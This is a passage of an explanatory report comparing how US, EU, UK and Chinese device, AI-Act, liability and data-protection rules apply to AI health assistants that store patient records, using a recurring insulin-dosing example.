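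*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups of healthcare providers want developers, rather than doctors, to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. Stored records make responsibility harder to divide. A developer can't prevent a nurse from entering a false statement in a chart, but it decides whether its assistant shows where the statement came from and how old it is.

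Some people outside the industry want the FDA to go further. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not their makers market them for health. Such oversight would cover the assistants most patients use, but the FDA would probably have to rely much less on a maker's stated purpose, and it might need a new law.

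In early November, the FDA was still only planning to develop a policy, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Formal guidance could take years. Covington recalls that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came only years later. In the meantime, companies learned from individual clearances what the agency would accept.

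### Medicare's ACCESS model and the TEMPO pilot

Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, has created a financial incentive to build such products. It normally pays for visits and procedures, which leaves little money for software used between them. Its ACCESS model, announced in December 2025 with a planned start in July 2026, is a voluntary ten-year test of paying for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. Participating healthcare organisations receive regular payments for managing a patient's condition, but they earn the full amount only if enough of their patients reach health targets.

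ACCESS covers diabetes, hypertension, kidney disease, chronic muscle and joint pain, depression and some related conditions. For patients with diabetes or hypertension, participants report measurements such as HbA1c and blood pressure at the start and again later. They must also send updates to the patient's regular doctor. These updates could help correct a medicine list if they are accurate.

The FDA linked a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) to this model. It lets selected companies supply certain digital devices for care under ACCESS without first getting the usual authorisation. Meanwhile, the companies collect data on how the devices perform with real patients and share it with the agency. The FDA planned to choose up to about ten companies in each of four clinical areas. Selection has begun, and MedTech Dive reports that the participants include makers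 of generative AI devices. One of them, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

TEMPO is therefore already trying an approach that the discussion paper only raises as a question, which is to accept less evidence before use in exchange for more afterwards. How well this protects patients depends on what the companies measure. As in a trial, HbA1c alone isn't enough. The data should also cover severe low blood sugar, emergency visits and errors in the stored medicine list, particularly because Medicare patients are older and night-time lows are more dangerous for them.

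Our patient is 62, which is too young for Medicare unless she qualifies through disability or kidney failure. If she joins an ACCESS programme at 65, her assistant may by then hold three more years of her history, and the programme's first measurements will be a good opportunity to check that history.

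## Device rules in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

If our patient lived in the EU, the UK or China, other rules would apply to the instruction "Raise your glargine from 24 to 26 units tonight." As in the United States, a lot would depend on the maker's intended purpose for the product. But EU law has no equivalent of the American exclusion for decision-support software, so whether a doctor or a patient reads the advice matters less there.

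### How the EU classifies medical software

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), adopted in 2017, covers software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease, but not lifestyle apps. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), a case about a program that helped doctors prescribe, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a software function is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect unsuitable drugs, interactions or excessive doses, even if the software doesn't act on the body. The case arose under an earlier law, but the MDR's definition is at least as broad. If the maker intends the assistant to give warnings such as that an eGFR of 28 is too low for metformin, that function is therefore probably a device in the EU, though it is hard to classify in the United States.

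Rule 11 of the MDR, which Lexaris reproduces, sets the class of software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on the harm those decisions could cause:

| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration in health | III |
| Serious deterioration in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

For all three classes, a notified body has to check the product before release. Notified bodies are independent organisations that EU governments authorise to assess devices. Makers themselves certify most products in class I, the lowest class.

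Too much insulin can kill, so the plain wording of Rule 11 suggests class III. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which isn't legally binding, also considers how directly the information determines treatment and how critical the patient's condition is. A company could therefore argue that adjusting insulin in stable type 2 diabetes involves a serious rather than critical condition, which would put its software in class IIb. That argument seems reasonable if the software changes the dose in steps of 2 units from one that a doctor has just confirmed, but it is less convincing if the assistant might start from a mistaken dose of 42 units.

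### Evidence before and after release

A device's class affects how much evidence its maker needs. The maker of any device must do a clinical evaluation, collecting and assessing data on whether the device works as intended and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. For class III devices, this must normally include a clinical investigation, a study of the device in people. Makers of class IIb devices can more often rely on published research or data from an equivalent device, so a patient might get class IIb software that nobody has tested on patients.

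After release, the maker must "actively and systematically" gather data on the device's safety and performance throughout its lifetime and use the data to update the clinical evaluation. It must also write a safety report at least once a year for class IIb and III devices, and every two years for class IIa. The maker would find errors in the stored history this way only if it decided to look for them.

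Makers must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. The definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to death or serious injury, even if nobody was harmed. If the assistant tells our patient to inject 44 units and she notices the mistake in time, the maker may still have to report it.

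The MDR's definition of an incident includes user errors that result from a product's design. A screen that accepts an entry of 42 without a check could be an example, even if the software calculated correctly from the dose in its records. A maker that is unsure whether an event is reportable must report it anyway. Patients and doctors can also report to the authority, which then informs the maker.

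Makers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. These reports could reveal that a product's medicine lists are getting worse over time, but only if the company counts outdated entries as incidents.

### The proposal to relax the device rules

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), including to Rule 11. Lawyers disagree about how the changes would affect software. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) says some software would move to a lower risk class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the changes modest and predicts that almost all medical device software will stay in class IIa or above.

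The insulin instruction would probably need outside checks under either reading because it could cause severe harm. The change matters more for self-management apps, such as those that interpret blood pressure trends without advising on doses. If such an app moved to class I, most of the AI Act's duties for medical devices would also no longer apply to it.

### What the AI Act adds

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Council of the EU, 2024) is a general law on AI that places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess the device, so an insulin function in class IIb or III would qualify.

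The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system on the market by then has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Assistants change so often that few are likely to keep this exemption for long, although companies may dispute whether a new language model or retrieval method is a significant change.

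The Commission also wanted to remove medical devices from most of the AI Act. Parliament and the Council rejected this in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. But the amended Act requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it can limit the high-risk duties because other product laws give equal protection. The Commission could therefore reduce some duties for medical devices a year before those duties take effect.

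Three of the Act's duties appear to address the problems of stored health records: data quality, logging and human oversight. The data quality duty mostly doesn't, because *Article 10* sets criteria for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system, and our patient's own record is not part of that data. A developer could train its model on excellent data and still have the assistant calculate her dose from a three-year-old medicine list.

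Under the EU AI Act, a clinic that uses a high-risk system must make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An outdated eGFR is arguably not relevant to a decision about metformin, but the Act doesn't mention the age of data. The duty doesn't apply to a patient who uses an assistant at home, because the Act excludes personal use.

The logging requirement is more useful. A high-risk system must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor its operation. A good log could show that an answer used an insulin dose of 42 units and where that number came from. But providers are required to keep logs for only six months. If the dose was entered in the health record after a chat two years ago, the log of that chat may no longer exist, so the assistant would need to store the source of each entry with the entry.

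The oversight duty requires systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. This works best in a clinic, which has to assign trained staff to the task. At home, the patient may be the only person overseeing the assistant and is also the person most likely to rely on it too much.

The Act's own rule on reporting serious incidents adds little for medical devices. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73*, makers of high-risk devices use this rule to report only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They would report our patient's overnight low through the MDR's system. If an assistant repeatedly gave worse advice to speakers of a minority language, its maker might have to report the problem under both.

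### Who must prove what after an injury

Product liability law determines who pays for the injuries that device law is meant to prevent. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly counts software as a product, even when a company supplies it free of charge.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier ones. EU countries have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. In June, about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late.

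Suppose our patient injects 44 units on the assistant's advice and has a seizure. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Most of the evidence will be on the company's servers. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the entries the assistant used. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm, or that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble mentions products that lack legally required logging, so the AI Act's logging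 duty could eventually help her in court.

If a case is still too difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the court also presumes a defect when the patient shows that one is likely. It can presume the causal link on the same basis. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. This is a big change for claims about language models, since few patients could explain why a model retrieved one entry and not another.

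Several of the directive's other rules matter when the cause is a wrong entry:

- If a nurse's mistake in the chart contributed to the injury, the company still owes our patient full compensation for damage its defective product caused.
- If she mistyped 24 as 42 herself, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. She could argue that typing errors are foreseeable and that a safe product would have queried the number.
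- The company can't exclude its liability through its terms of use, although its instructions and warnings affect what safety people can expect.
- If a later software update causes the defect, the company can't escape liability by showing that the original version was safe. Failing to supply a necessary safety update counts too.

The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. If the assistant merged our patient's history with her father's and she had to pay someone to separate the records, she could arguably claim the cost even if neither person was hurt. This is the closest the directive comes to protecting the record itself. But according to its preamble, information is not a product, so a false diagnosis imported from a clinic wouldn't by itself be a defective product. She would have to show that the assistant handled the diagnosis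 unsafely.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market. The limit is 25 years for injuries that take a long time to appear, which could matter if years of bad advice slowly damaged a patient's kidneys.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has two sets of device rules. Great Britain uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older EU law. Northern Ireland uses the EU's MDR, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also enforces, according to the UK government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum*. The older rules put much medical software in class I, where makers certify it themselves, so an app could need an outside check in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. The MHRA has long planned to raise the class of riskier products. The insulin instruction might already belong in a higher class, but the rules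 predate software that gives doses in conversation.

British device law has no separate category for language models that talk to patients. In a 2023 blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device*, the MHRA said that a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is one. As in the United States, this leaves a difficulty when a chatbot's maker disclaims medical use.

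The MHRA has been studying such products in its AI Airlock, a programme in which regulators and companies test AI devices together. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) stresses that the programme is not a route to market, so taking part doesn't mean a product is approved. The pilot involved four companies and included work on making language models more transparent and less prone to error.

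The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* describes how people may check a device less carefully once they are used to accurate answers, and concludes that human oversight may not work as a "fixed" safety control. If the maker of an assistant with memory relies on our patient to confirm last night's dose, it should therefore measure whether she still reads the question after a year.

The other finding is that a language model's behaviour can take a device beyond its intended purpose even if the maker changes nothing. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, which covers a workshop limited to language models, adds that frequent updates make it hard to keep track of how safe a device is. These findings identify plausible risks but don't show how often they occur. An NHS England team also used the Airlock to explore how to plan updates to a language-model tool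 in advance (Templeman-Coleman, 2026, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*).

On 6 October 2026, the MHRA announced a third phase, which will include longer-term testing, according to its *AI Airlock* page. That could make it a good place to study medicine lists as they age. The results and advice from a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare are meant to inform new rules for Great Britain.

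Great Britain has made more progress on its monitoring rules than on its classification rules. Since June 2025, makers of devices sold there have had to follow a surveillance plan and report serious incidents within the same time limits as in the EU. Patients can also report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

The National Health Service (NHS) in England also has two safety standards for health software, whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the maker and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Each requires a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, a hazard log and a written safety case. Neither limits how old a record entry can be, but a competent officer would list an outdated insulin dose or a merged record as a hazard and explain how to control it. If a patient downloads an assistant herself, no NHS organisation has to complete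 the DCB0160 process first.

### China

In China, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) regulates devices, and the National Health Commission supervises hospitals and their use of AI, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025).

Under the NMPA's 2021 guidance on classifying AI medical software, software is a device if its core function is to analyse data from medical devices for a medical purpose. Software that works from other information, such as a patient's account of her symptoms or the conclusions of a test report, is not a device. An assistant that keeps long-term health records uses both kinds of data. It is probably a device if it analyses readings from a patient's glucose sensor to adjust her insulin, but its status is less clear if it gives similar advice after she describes her week in a chat. Devices that use a new and unproven algorithm to advise on medicines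 are in class III, the highest class, and need the NMPA's approval.

The rules on medical practice are stricter. China's national rules of 8 February 2022 prohibit using AI to generate prescriptions (Mok, 2022, *Implementing Rules for Overseeing Online Diagnosis and Treatment*). The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription, and AI software may not replace a doctor in providing care. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for the Administration of Internet Hospitals* (2024) cite the national rules as part of their legal basis, so those rules still mattered almost three years later.

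Wang Lixiang, a former head of emergency medicine at a military hospital in Beijing, defends the ban in Global Times' *Banning AI from prescribing medicines aims to safeguard people's health*. Wang argues that AI can be a good assistant, but people without medical training can't describe their illnesses accurately enough for it to treat them by itself. Bean and colleagues' experiment supports part of this argument, because users often left out details the chatbots needed.

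These rules govern medical institutions that provide care online, so they don't clearly cover a technology company whose app gives health advice. Afu can explain what a high fasting glucose means, but the rules still require a doctor to prescribe any new drug. It is less clear whether telling a patient who already has insulin to take 26 units instead of 24 counts as prescribing. A cautious company would refer dose questions to a doctor. At nearly 20 million consultations a day, that would mean nearly 200,000 referrals daily even if only one consultation in 100 concerned a dose.

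China generally allows online treatment only as follow-up for common and chronic diseases, and the doctor must see evidence of an earlier diagnosis. China also bans AI from prescribing, but a doctor who complies with the ban may still prescribe based on an AI's mistake, for example if the assistant's summary of the patient's history leaves out a blood pressure drug such as lisinopril.

### The same insulin instruction under each system

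If a company openly intends its assistant to adjust insulin, the main requirements are:

| | EU | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks it before release | A notified body | An approved body, or the maker alone if it is in class I | The NMPA, if it is in class III |
| Clinical evidence | A clinical evaluation, normally with a study in people for class III | A clinical evaluation under the older rules | A clinical evaluation, which may require a trial |
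| Who must report a harmful error | The maker, to the national authority | The maker, to the MHRA | The maker, to the national monitoring system |
| Time limit after a death | 10 days | 10 days | 7 days |
| Time limit after other serious harm | 15 days, or 10 if unexpected | 15 days, or 10 if unexpected | 20 days |

A general chatbot that gives the same instruction despite its maker's disclaimer might not go through any of these checks. A patient in the EU could still sue under the new directive, because liability doesn't depend on whether the software is a medical device.

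These device rules, the AI Act and the liability directive do not expressly require an assistant to check whether a stored entry is out of date or belongs to someone else, but general duties cover the problem indirectly. The MDR requires makers to reduce the risks that arise when software interacts with other computer systems, which could include importing the wrong person's data. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. A regulator could reasonably apply both duties to a wrong insulin dose, but neither sets a test for an assistant's memory.

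Data protection law addresses errors in stored records more directly than device rules do. The GDPR and its British counterpart require organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and China's Personal Information Protection Law requires them to avoid harming people through inaccurate or incomplete data. These duties clearly apply if an assistant files a father's insulin dose of 30 units under his daughter's name. Her eGFR of 52 from 14 months ago is a harder case, because it is still an accurate record of the laboratory's result. It becomes misleading only when the assistant treats it as her current kidney function.
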